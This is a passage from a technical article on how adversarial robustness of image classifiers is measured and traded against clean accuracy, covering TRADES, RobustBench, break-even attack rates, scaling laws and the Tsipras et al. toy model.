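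The identity is also a quick check on published results. Jung and Szyller report a clean accuracy of 84.22% and an attack success rate of 41.31% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Multiplying the clean accuracy by one minus the attack success rate gives 49.43%, which matches the robust accuracy they report. For an ImageNet network trained with MART, a form of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified examples, they report 24.77% clean and 12.76% robust accuracy. The attack success rate should then be 48.5%, but they report 77.73%, possibly because the two measurements used different perturbation budgets. They mention both 4/255 and 8/255 for their ImageNet tests.

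### Which inputs to count

The last column of the table is one minus the robust accuracy, so it includes errors the model makes without any attack. An attack program that returned every image unchanged would "succeed" on 5% of images against model A, 20% against B and 90% against the constant model.

Counting clean errors as attack successes distorts comparisons between models. Suppose one model has 95% clean accuracy and another has 80%, and an attack spoils half of each model's correct answers. With clean errors included, the attack's success rate is 52.5% against the first model and 60% against the second, which wrongly suggests that the less accurate model is easier to attack.

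*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calculates the success rate over the originally correct inputs for an untargeted attack, but over all inputs for a targeted one. It picks each image's target at random from the wrong labels. On ten balanced classes, the model that always answers "cat" would still have an untargeted attack success rate of 0%, but its targeted rate would be 10% even without any perturbation, because nine in ten images are not cats and "cat" is the target for one in nine of those.

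If the tester attacks every image, including those the model already misclassifies, a perturbation may accidentally make the model classify one of those images correctly. This raises the measured accuracy above the product in the identity. The tester can prevent this by not attacking misclassified images, since they already count as errors.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the same relationship as a sum of errors:

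$$\underbrace{P\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some permitted } \delta\big)}_{\text{robust error}} = \underbrace{P\big(f(x)\neq y\big)}_{\text{natural error}} + \underbrace{P\big(f(x)=y,\ \text{but } f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some permitted } \delta\big)}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

Natural error is one minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across. It equals clean accuracy times the attack success rate. Model A's robust error of 62% consists of 5% natural error and 57% boundary error. Model B's robust error of 56% consists of 20% natural error and 36% boundary error, which is 15 points more natural error and 21 points less boundary error than A. The constant model's robust error of 90% is all natural error, because a model that never changes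 its answer has no decision boundary.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a classifier with perfect clean accuracy can be fooled on every input. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ with alternating negative and positive labels. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on clean inputs, follows the stripes exactly. Its natural error is 0%, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%.

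The useless classifier scores better by this measure. But the attacker in this example can move any input into a stripe where the other label is correct, so the Bayes-optimal classifier is right to change its answer. The allowed change is too large for the task, as it was for the MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues turned into other digits. The example shows that robust error alone can favour a classifier that always gives the same answer, but it does not show that real images require a trade-off between clean and robust error.

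Zhang and colleagues used the decomposition to design a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs. The second compares the model's outputs on the altered and original inputs, and it is large when a permitted change alters the output a lot. The weight $\beta$ (written as $1/\lambda$ in the paper) balances the two terms. In the striped example, a very small $\beta$ leads to the Bayes-optimal classifier and a very large one to the constant classifier. The second term does not include the true label $y$, so a constant model reduces it to zero, and only the first term penalizes such a model.

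Ordinary adversarial training instead minimises the loss on altered inputs, $\max_\delta L(f(x+\delta),y)$, and has no separate weight for clean accuracy. TRADES finds its perturbations with projected gradient descent, after first moving each image by a tiny random amount. It needs this move because the outputs for the original and altered images are identical when the search starts at the original, so the gradient of their difference is zero and gives the search no direction.

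Zhang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with different values of the weight $\beta$ and attacked each version with 20 gradient steps and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The attack success rates below follow from the identity.

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 71% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 49% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 43% |
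| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 38% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 2.4. The attack success rate falls throughout, so a designer who looked only at that column would choose the largest weight without noticing that the last step reduces clean accuracy more than it improves robust accuracy.

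### How common must attacks be?

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how many inputs attackers alter. Suppose they alter a share $q$ of the inputs that a model receives. If $C$ is its clean accuracy and $R$ its robust accuracy, the share of all inputs it classifies correctly is

$$(1-q)\,C + q\,R.$$

For model A this is $0.95-0.57q$, and for model B it is $0.80-0.36q$. B does better when

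$$0.80 - 0.36q > 0.95 - 0.57q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > \frac{0.15}{0.21} \approx 0.71.$$

Model B has the higher robust accuracy, but it gets more inputs right overall only if attackers alter more than about 71% of them. If they alter 1%, Model A is right 94.4% of the time and Model B 79.6%.

If a change in training lowers clean accuracy by $\Delta C$ and raises robust accuracy by $\Delta R$, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of inputs that attackers alter exceeds $\Delta C/(\Delta C+\Delta R)$. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, this break-even share is 19% for raising the weight from 0.1 to 1, 34% for 1 to 2, and 59% for 2 to 5.

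*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses a weighted average of this kind and calls it "Weighted Robust Accuracy". *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) weights the two accuracies equally, which amounts to assuming that attackers alter half of all inputs. In its CIFAR-10 tests, a standard network had 94.57% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, for an average of 47.29%. A network trained with TRADES had 83.00% and 49.03%, for an average of 66.02%. However, the TRADES network has the higher weighted average only if attackers alter more than about 19% of inputs. If they altered 1%, the standard network would be right 93.6% of the time and the TRADES network 82.7%.

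The formula assumes that $q$ is fixed and doesn't depend on the model. In practice, a model that is easy to fool may attract more attackers. Attackers may also choose the starting inputs that are easiest to attack, in which case the model's accuracy on altered inputs will be lower than its robust accuracy on an ordinary test set.

### When some errors cost more than others

The calculation so far also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. Carlini and colleagues note that an error on an adversarial input can matter more or less than an ordinary one, depending on the application. If attacks are very unlikely and errors on adversarial inputs do little harm, they say, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

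Let an error on an altered input cost $k$ times as much as an error on an ordinary one. The expected cost per input is then

$$(1-q)(1-C) + k\,q\,(1-R),$$

and the break-even share becomes

$$q = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C + k\,\Delta R}.$$

For models A and B, $\Delta C$ is 0.15 and $\Delta R$ is 0.06. If an error under attack does 10 times as much harm as an ordinary error, B is the better choice once attackers alter more than 20% of inputs. At 100 times the harm, the threshold is 2.4%, and at 1,000 times it is 0.25%. A bank might lose a few pence whenever it wrongly queries a payment but thousands of pounds whenever a fraud gets through, so it could sensibly choose B even if fraud is rare. A would be the better choice for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

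These calculations are for testers who expect attackers. Someone testing worst-case reliability has no attack share to put into the formula, because chance disturbances are hardly ever the worst possible ones. They need to know whether failures exist and how bad they would be, and should report clean and robust accuracy separately rather than combining them in one average.

### Detectors also have a clean cost

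Some defences try to detect altered inputs and refuse to classify them. False alarms on clean inputs make these defences less useful, just as a loss of clean accuracy would.

False alarms can do a lot of harm even if they are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images, of which attackers have altered 1,000, and its detector flags 90% of the altered images and 2% of the clean ones. It raises 900 correct alarms and 19,980 false ones, so about 96% of its alarms are false. Even if all 900 attacks would otherwise have succeeded, the detector is worth using only if a successful attack does at least 22 times as much harm as refusing an ordinary image.

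Every detector has a threshold that its designer can adjust. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more clean inputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend showing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of altered inputs the detector catches against the share of clean inputs it refuses at every threshold. Without the curve, a designer could quote the catch rate from a strict threshold and the false-alarm rate from a lenient one. They add that it may matter whether a detector refuses inputs that are merely noisy. This is acceptable in some applications, but in others the system must classify a grainy photograph even if it may refuse an adversarial one.

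### Why one budget is not enough

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 8/255 are two points on the same curve. Let $r(x)$ again be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify $x$, with $r(x)=0$ if the model is wrong to begin with. The robustness curve gives the share of inputs that need a perturbation larger than $\epsilon$:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i) > \epsilon\,\big].$$

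The term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\epsilon=0$ the curve gives clean accuracy. The curve cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget still permits every smaller perturbation.

Two models can have the same clean accuracy and very different curves. Suppose each is tested on five images. The smallest successful perturbations against one model are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, in units of 1/255. Against the other they are 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Here are the accuracies at three budgets:

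| Smallest successful perturbations | Budget 0 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 80% | 80% | 0% |

A test at 4/255 and a test at 8/255 would pick different winners.

A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve. With a fixed-budget attack, the tester can use binary search to look for the smallest budget that works on each image. Either way, the measured curve is only an upper bound on the true one.

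Dong and colleagues found that, under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, a TRADES model was more accurate than one with ordinary adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15, so the two models' accuracy curves cross. The larger budget is nearly five times the usual 8/255, and changes that large may well make some images unrecognisable, so this reversal probably matters little in practice.

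### Rankings that change with the budget

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, looked for such reversals across 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. They ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets, using 1,000 images for each dataset. Under the $\ell_2$ norm on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places.

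One CIFAR-10 model was trained against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations together, and another against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only. At the standard $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the model with mixed training kept 58.9% accuracy and the $\ell_\infty$ model kept 71.1%. At larger budgets, the model with mixed training was more accurate. A leaderboard that reported only the 0.5 budget would show the 12-point gap but not the reversal.

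The ImageNet result is weaker evidence than it seems because three of the ten models kept nearly the same accuracy at the standard budget (53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%), so a difference of a few images could change their order. Scionis and colleagues also found only one pair of models whose $\ell_\infty$ curves crossed beyond the standard budget, which suggests most of the changes in order happen at smaller budgets. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain by near-ties, because so many models moved by five places or more.

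The ranking also depends on the norm. A CIFAR-10 model trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations ranked first of the 20 under that norm but 13th under $\ell_0$, 14th under $\ell_1$ and 16th under $\ell_2$. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.5% at the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget and 9.1% at an $\ell_1$ budget of 12.

Scionis and colleagues propose the score behind these ranks as a replacement for accuracy at a single budget. For each model, they run a set of minimum-norm attacks, keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image and measure the area under the resulting curve. They divide that area by the area for an imaginary model that is as hard to fool on each image as the best of the real models. A score of 1 would mean that no other model in the group did better on any image.

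The score removes the need to pick a budget, but very different robustness curves can have the same score, because the area under a curve equals the average size of the smallest successful perturbation. Both five-image models above average 4/255. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a model is stronger at small budgets or large ones, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them. Their attacks all follow gradients, so a model that masks its gradients could also get an undeservedly high score.

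The area under the curve of accuracy against budget must also be read together with clean accuracy. The constant model's accuracy stays at 10% however large the budget is, so its area over $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0 to 1 is 0.1. A model that classified every image correctly up to a budget of 0.09, nearly three times the usual 8/255, and failed on all of them beyond it would have a smaller area, 0.09.

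### Averages that hide weak inputs

Each point on a robustness curve is still an average over inputs. A robust accuracy of 60% could mean that a model withstands attacks on 60% of the images in every class, or on all images in six classes and none in the other four. Jung and Szyller argue that such averages give no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack, and they devised a test that plants weak cases.

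They took 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, chosen because a small change seemed likely to alter their label, and gave each one the wrong label that an earlier model had rated second most likely. For example, a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered dataset with ordinary adversarial training, and it learned the wrong label for 67.4% of the mislabeled images. For each of these, they searched for a perturbation within 8/255 that would make the network give the original, correct label.

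The search succeeded for 91.10% of the learned images, compared with an attack success rate of 36.82% on ordinary test images against the same network. Jung and Szyller take the gap as evidence that standard tests miss many failures.

However, the two percentages measure different things. An ordinary attack has to change the network's answer from right to wrong, despite what the network has learned about dogs. The search on a planted image changes a wrong answer back to the right one. The thousands of correctly labelled dogs in the training set make this easier, so it is not surprising that the network's answer changes.

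A comparison in the paper's appendix supports this reading. When the researchers planted randomly chosen images with random wrong labels, the network learned only 3% of them, about 15 images. The search succeeded for 80% of those, but with so few images this figure is very rough. When random images were given the second most likely label, the network learned 13.4% and the search succeeded for 85% of those. Most of the gap between 36.82% and 91.10% therefore seems to come from the wrong labels and not from the careful choice of weak images.

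The planted images are also a poor basis for ranking defences. The search succeeded for 91.10% of the learned images after ordinary adversarial training but only 64.29% after TRADES, although the ordinary attack success rates were similar, at 36.82% and 38.65%. The two search success rates cover different sets of images, because the TRADES network had learned 98% of the wrong labels and the other network 67.4%. The search may have succeeded less often after TRADES only because that network had memorised the wrong labels more firmly.

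Ordinary test images provide more direct evidence that averages hide weak cases. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports the accuracy of a large CIFAR-10 network, trained on a mixture of clean and altered images, at five budgets:

| Budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.19% | 88.98% | 82.62% | 69.40% | 48.27% |

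The network kept the right answer on nearly half of the images when every pixel value could change by eight brightness levels. Yet on about 5% of the images, a change of one level turned a right answer into a wrong one.

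## How much clean accuracy do robust models lose?

The highest-ranked robust classifier for CIFAR-10 labels 93.68% of clean images correctly. That is about one percentage point below a standard network on the same leaderboard (94.78%) and nearly six points below the best published standard classifier (99.5%). On harder datasets, the loss in accuracy is larger and depends even more on which standard classifier is used for comparison.

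### How RobustBench ranks models

RobustBench ranks models separately for each dataset and norm, with a fixed budget for each ranking. It also ranks models by their average accuracy under common corruptions, with no attacker. The maintainers run AutoAttack on each model themselves, and also list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained with any attack.

Croce and colleagues admit to their leaderboard only models that a standard attack can test reliably. A model must in general have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often mask their gradients, so testing them properly requires an attack designed for them. The rules also exclude useful methods that rely on randomness, such as randomised smoothing. Croce and colleagues accept that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard,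 and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that follows the rules. One admitted network kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the Square Attack had been much more effective than the gradient attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues reran the Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

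A similar problem affects the top of the table. MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after adversarial training to remove small deviations of its internal features from their average. Adding it to the best CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and hardly changed clean accuracy, at 93.60%. An attack that replaced the operator with a smoother function when computing gradients then reduced robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% without MeanSparse. The same happened with a second CIFAR-10 network (71.07% without the operator, 72.08% with it, 68.94% after the stronger attack) and a CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench (42.66%, 44.78% and 42.25%). The apparent gains seem to have come from gradients that were less useful to the attack.

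The leaderboard therefore ranks the plain network first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. This network is a 94-layer WideResNet, a common type of convolutional network. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

### Which standard model is the right comparison?

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, which leaves the loss in clean accuracy unclear. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 RobustBench models published from 2018 to 2024. Bunzel took the robust models' clean accuracies from the leaderboard and the standard ("vanilla") accuracies from published results, without training any networks.

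The table shows the average clean accuracy of the robust models and how many percentage points lower it is than the accuracy of different standard models. The last column includes only the ten most robust models for each task.

| Task | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to matching architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Top ten: gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
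| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The best standard models reach 99.50% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. They often have better architectures than the robust models, and some were pretrained on very large external image datasets, so robustness doesn't explain the whole accuracy gap. Comparing models with the same architecture removes about half of the gap on ImageNet and more than a third on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$.

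To account for progress over time, Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best standard model of its year. This barely changed the result, because standard models had already reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019. Leaving out models marked as using extra data did not change the best figure on any task, though Bunzel warns that the marking may miss some kinds of pretraining.

Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these matches are approximate because nobody had published the standard accuracy of that exact architecture. For example, WideResNet-40-8 stands in for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. Even when the match is exact, the standard accuracy depends on the training recipe. Bunzel uses 96.0% for a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists one at 94.78%.

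On CIFAR-100, the approximate matches appear to contain a mistake. Bunzel puts the top model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its match. The match must then have 95.34% accuracy, exactly the figure Bunzel gives for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, 5.6 points more than the top model. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is more believable, though it comes from only ten models.

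The averages also describe the field's history better than its present state. The 98 CIFAR-10 models include four with less than 2% accuracy under attack, and one with certified robustness that classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. A designer choosing a model today should compare the best current robust models with the best standard model available to them. Measuring how much adversarial training itself reduces clean accuracy requires the same network trained with and without it on the same data, a comparison that published results seldom provide.

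### How many attacks justify the cost?

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on the break-even share of attacked inputs, $\Delta C/(\Delta C+\Delta R)$. For the top CIFAR-10 model and the standard network on the leaderboard, which has 0% robust accuracy, this share is

$$\frac{94.78-93.68}{(94.78-93.68)+73.71} \approx 1.5\%.$$

Using the MeanSparse version with its original 75.28% gives the same answer. The top model breaks even at about 7% when compared with a 99.5% standard model that is assumed to have no robustness.

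These are the break-even shares for four CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard:

| Robust model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even against 94.78% | Break-even against 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 15% | 22% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 16% | 22% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.5% | 7% |

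The first two models date from 2018 and 2019. Both clean and robust accuracy have risen since then, so a designer can now get much higher robust accuracy with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy.

The 1.5% figure comes from a comparison that somewhat favors the robust model, because the standard network is a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million weights, while the robust one is far larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard has 92.16% clean and 67.73% robust accuracy, which gives a break-even share of 3.7%. It was also trained on synthetic images, which might have improved the standard network too.

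On CIFAR-100, the top robust model has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. If standard models misclassify every attacked input, the robust model matches the overall accuracy of a standard WideResNet-28-10 when about 11% of inputs are attacked, and that of the best standard model when about 33% are. Few services are likely to face attacks on a third of their inputs, but if an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 33% threshold falls to about 5%.

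### Synthetic images and larger networks

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, which is too few for a large network to learn robustness well, so researchers now train an image generator to produce millions more. The quality of these images matters as well as their number. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million synthetic images in 2021 has 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy. The same architecture, trained in 2023 with only 20 million images from a better generator, has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy.

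Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect directly. They trained the same network with different proportions of real and synthetic images, then attacked it with 40 steps of projected gradient descent:

| Synthetic share of training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
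| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Adding synthetic images raised both clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points. The network trained without them had probably overfitted its training images, so much of its low clean accuracy came from a shortage of data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet on synthetic images alone, which reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

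Larger networks can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, moving from a WideResNet with 36 million weights to one with 267 million raised clean accuracy from 72.58% to 75.22% and robust accuracy from 38.83% to 42.67%, with 50 million synthetic images used for each. The larger network needs more computation both to train and to classify each image.

### Vision transformers

Wu and colleagues used these synthetic images to train vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and combines information from each patch with information from all the others, whereas a convolutional network starts by combining neighbouring pixels. Transformers usually need a lot of data, and earlier robust transformers had done worse than WideResNets on CIFAR-10.

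When both models were trained equally long with 50 million synthetic images, a transformer with 85 million weights reached 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy, compared with 93.25% and 70.69% for the WideResNet with 267 million weights. Wu and colleagues then trained a transformer with 302 million weights for five times as long, and it reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper's detailed results list the latter as 74.94%.

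This transformer is not on the leaderboard, but its clean and robust accuracies are both higher than those of the top model there. Its clean accuracy is also higher than that of the leaderboard's standard network, so in that comparison the robust model loses no clean accuracy. Compared with a standard model that has 99.5% clean accuracy, it has the same overall accuracy when attackers alter about 5% of inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is a little less accurate, but outsiders have been able to attack it through the leaderboard, which is a useful check given what happened to MeanSparse.

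On CIFAR-100, a transformer improved clean accuracy much more than robust accuracy. It reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for the WideResNet. Its clean accuracy is slightly above the 80.75% of a standard WideResNet-28-10 but almost 14 points below that of the best standard model.

Wu and colleagues also varied the weight that TRADES places on keeping the output stable. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%. Zhang and colleagues had found that a larger weight improved robustness in their much smaller network. A weight that improves robustness in one network may therefore reduce both kinds of accuracy in another.

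### Combining a robust and a standard classifier

A designer can also combine the outputs of two networks, a standard one to help with clean images and a robust one to limit the damage from attacks. MixedNUTS does this without further training. On CIFAR-10, it combines a standard ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16 and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. A related method, adaptive smoothing, trains a third network to control the mixture and reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy.

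MixedNUTS has 1.5 points higher clean accuracy and 4.0 points lower robust accuracy than Bartoldson and colleagues' network. It is the better choice if attackers alter fewer than about 27% of inputs and all errors are equally harmful.

The case for mixing is stronger on CIFAR-100. MixedNUTS ranks third by robust accuracy, with 41.80%, but has 83.08% clean accuracy. The top-ranked model has 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy. MixedNUTS is almost eight points better on clean images and less than one point worse under attack, so the top-ranked model would get more inputs right only if attackers altered over 90% of them. The main drawback is that every prediction requires running two large networks.

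### Two training methods from 2026

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to the model's decision boundary that a change of 0.8/255 is enough to cause an error. Using weaker perturbations on these images during training hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy. Their method, RAAT, uses this finding and adds a rule that the network's output on a blend of two attacked copies of an image should match the same blend of its outputs on the copies before the attack.

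On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, a small network, the earlier method ReBAT had 82.09% clean and 50.72% robust accuracy. Adding RAAT raised both slightly, to 82.76% and 51.65%. More data has a much larger effect. The same architecture, trained in 2021 with 100 million synthetic images, has 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) report the accuracy of the same network before and after adversarial training, a comparison that VanillaBench mostly lacks. Their vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, had 96.26% clean and 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.2 points to 85.04% and raised robust accuracy to 41.16%. The break-even share is about 21%, far above the figures for the best models on the leaderboard.

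Their own method, SAFT, finds the weights with the largest gradients under attack and trains only those, less than 4% of the total in this network. It reached 82.55% clean and 41.61% robust accuracy. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gains less than half a point of robust accuracy, so it improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 85% of inputs. Its advantage is that training needs about 15% less memory. Combined with TRADES, SAFT did slightly better on clean images than training all the weights (87.00% against 86.24%) and slightly worse under AutoAttack (41.04% against 41.38%). The team acknowledges that SAFT does not eliminate the trade-off.

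### How far can more computing power go?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data alone could solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They varied the quality of the images by using several generators and settings, and measured it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the two match.

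They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the FID, so better images lower the loss. The formula made accurate predictions for two sets of synthetic images that the team had not used to fit it.

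According to the formula, network size and data should increase at about the same rate when the images are good enough. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their best model, trained with more computation, reached 73.71%.

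The same formula predicts that even with unlimited images of perfect quality, robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is about the level the team estimated for people. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. The team's best model took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, nearly a billion times fewer.

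The estimate of $10^{30}$ operations is much less certain than the advice about network size, which the team tested by training new models. The largest network used to fit the formula took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, by the team's rule of 7,822 operations per weight and training image. The prediction therefore extends the curve to about four billion times as many operations, and a small error in an exponent would change the answer greatly. All the networks were also WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES.

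Zimmerli and colleagues found diminishing returns in a very different test. They gave 36 image classifiers pictures that had been altered without access to the models and with no limit on the norm of the changes. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2 points lower for models with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower for models ten times as large. Larger models tended to have more data, so the two effects partly overlap. The results support the view that robustness improves slowly with scale, but they are not evidence for or against a 90% limit at 8/255.

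The transformer result is more directly relevant to the prediction. Wu and colleagues beat Bartoldson and colleagues' best model by more than a point, using 50 million different synthetic images of slightly lower quality instead of 300 million. The WideResNet curve is therefore not a limit on what other architectures can achieve with the same data.

It is less clear that the transformer used computation more efficiently. Wu and colleagues put their smaller transformer at 21.85 billion operations per image, and it trained about 3.25 times as fast as the larger, record-setting one. This suggests that the larger one uses roughly 70 billion operations per image, compared with 38.8 billion for a WideResNet-70-16, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work on each image. Finding out whether transformers would reach 90% sooner, or level off at a different point, would require fitting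 the same kind of curve to them.

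## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Robust models have come close to ordinary ones in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they still lose a lot on harder datasets. If the cause is too little data or too small a network, designers can hope to remove the loss. The loss could also be inherent in the task, so that no robust classifier could avoid it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple task of that kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, and researchers have argued since then about whether real images resemble it.

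### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally common labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one fairly reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

Each weak feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta y$, a small shift from zero towards the label.

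With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right with probability $\Phi(3)$, or about 99.9%. The first feature is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier built for clean accuracy will rely on the average.

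An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon=0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak feature, which moves the mean of the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. Under this attack, the averaging classifier is right with probability $\Phi(-3)$, about 0.1%. The same budget cannot change the sign of the first feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

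Tsipras and colleagues proved that training produces these two classifiers when the model is a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier. Their proof assumes slightly stronger weak features ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$) and unlimited data. Standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, and its clean and robust accuracy are both $p$.

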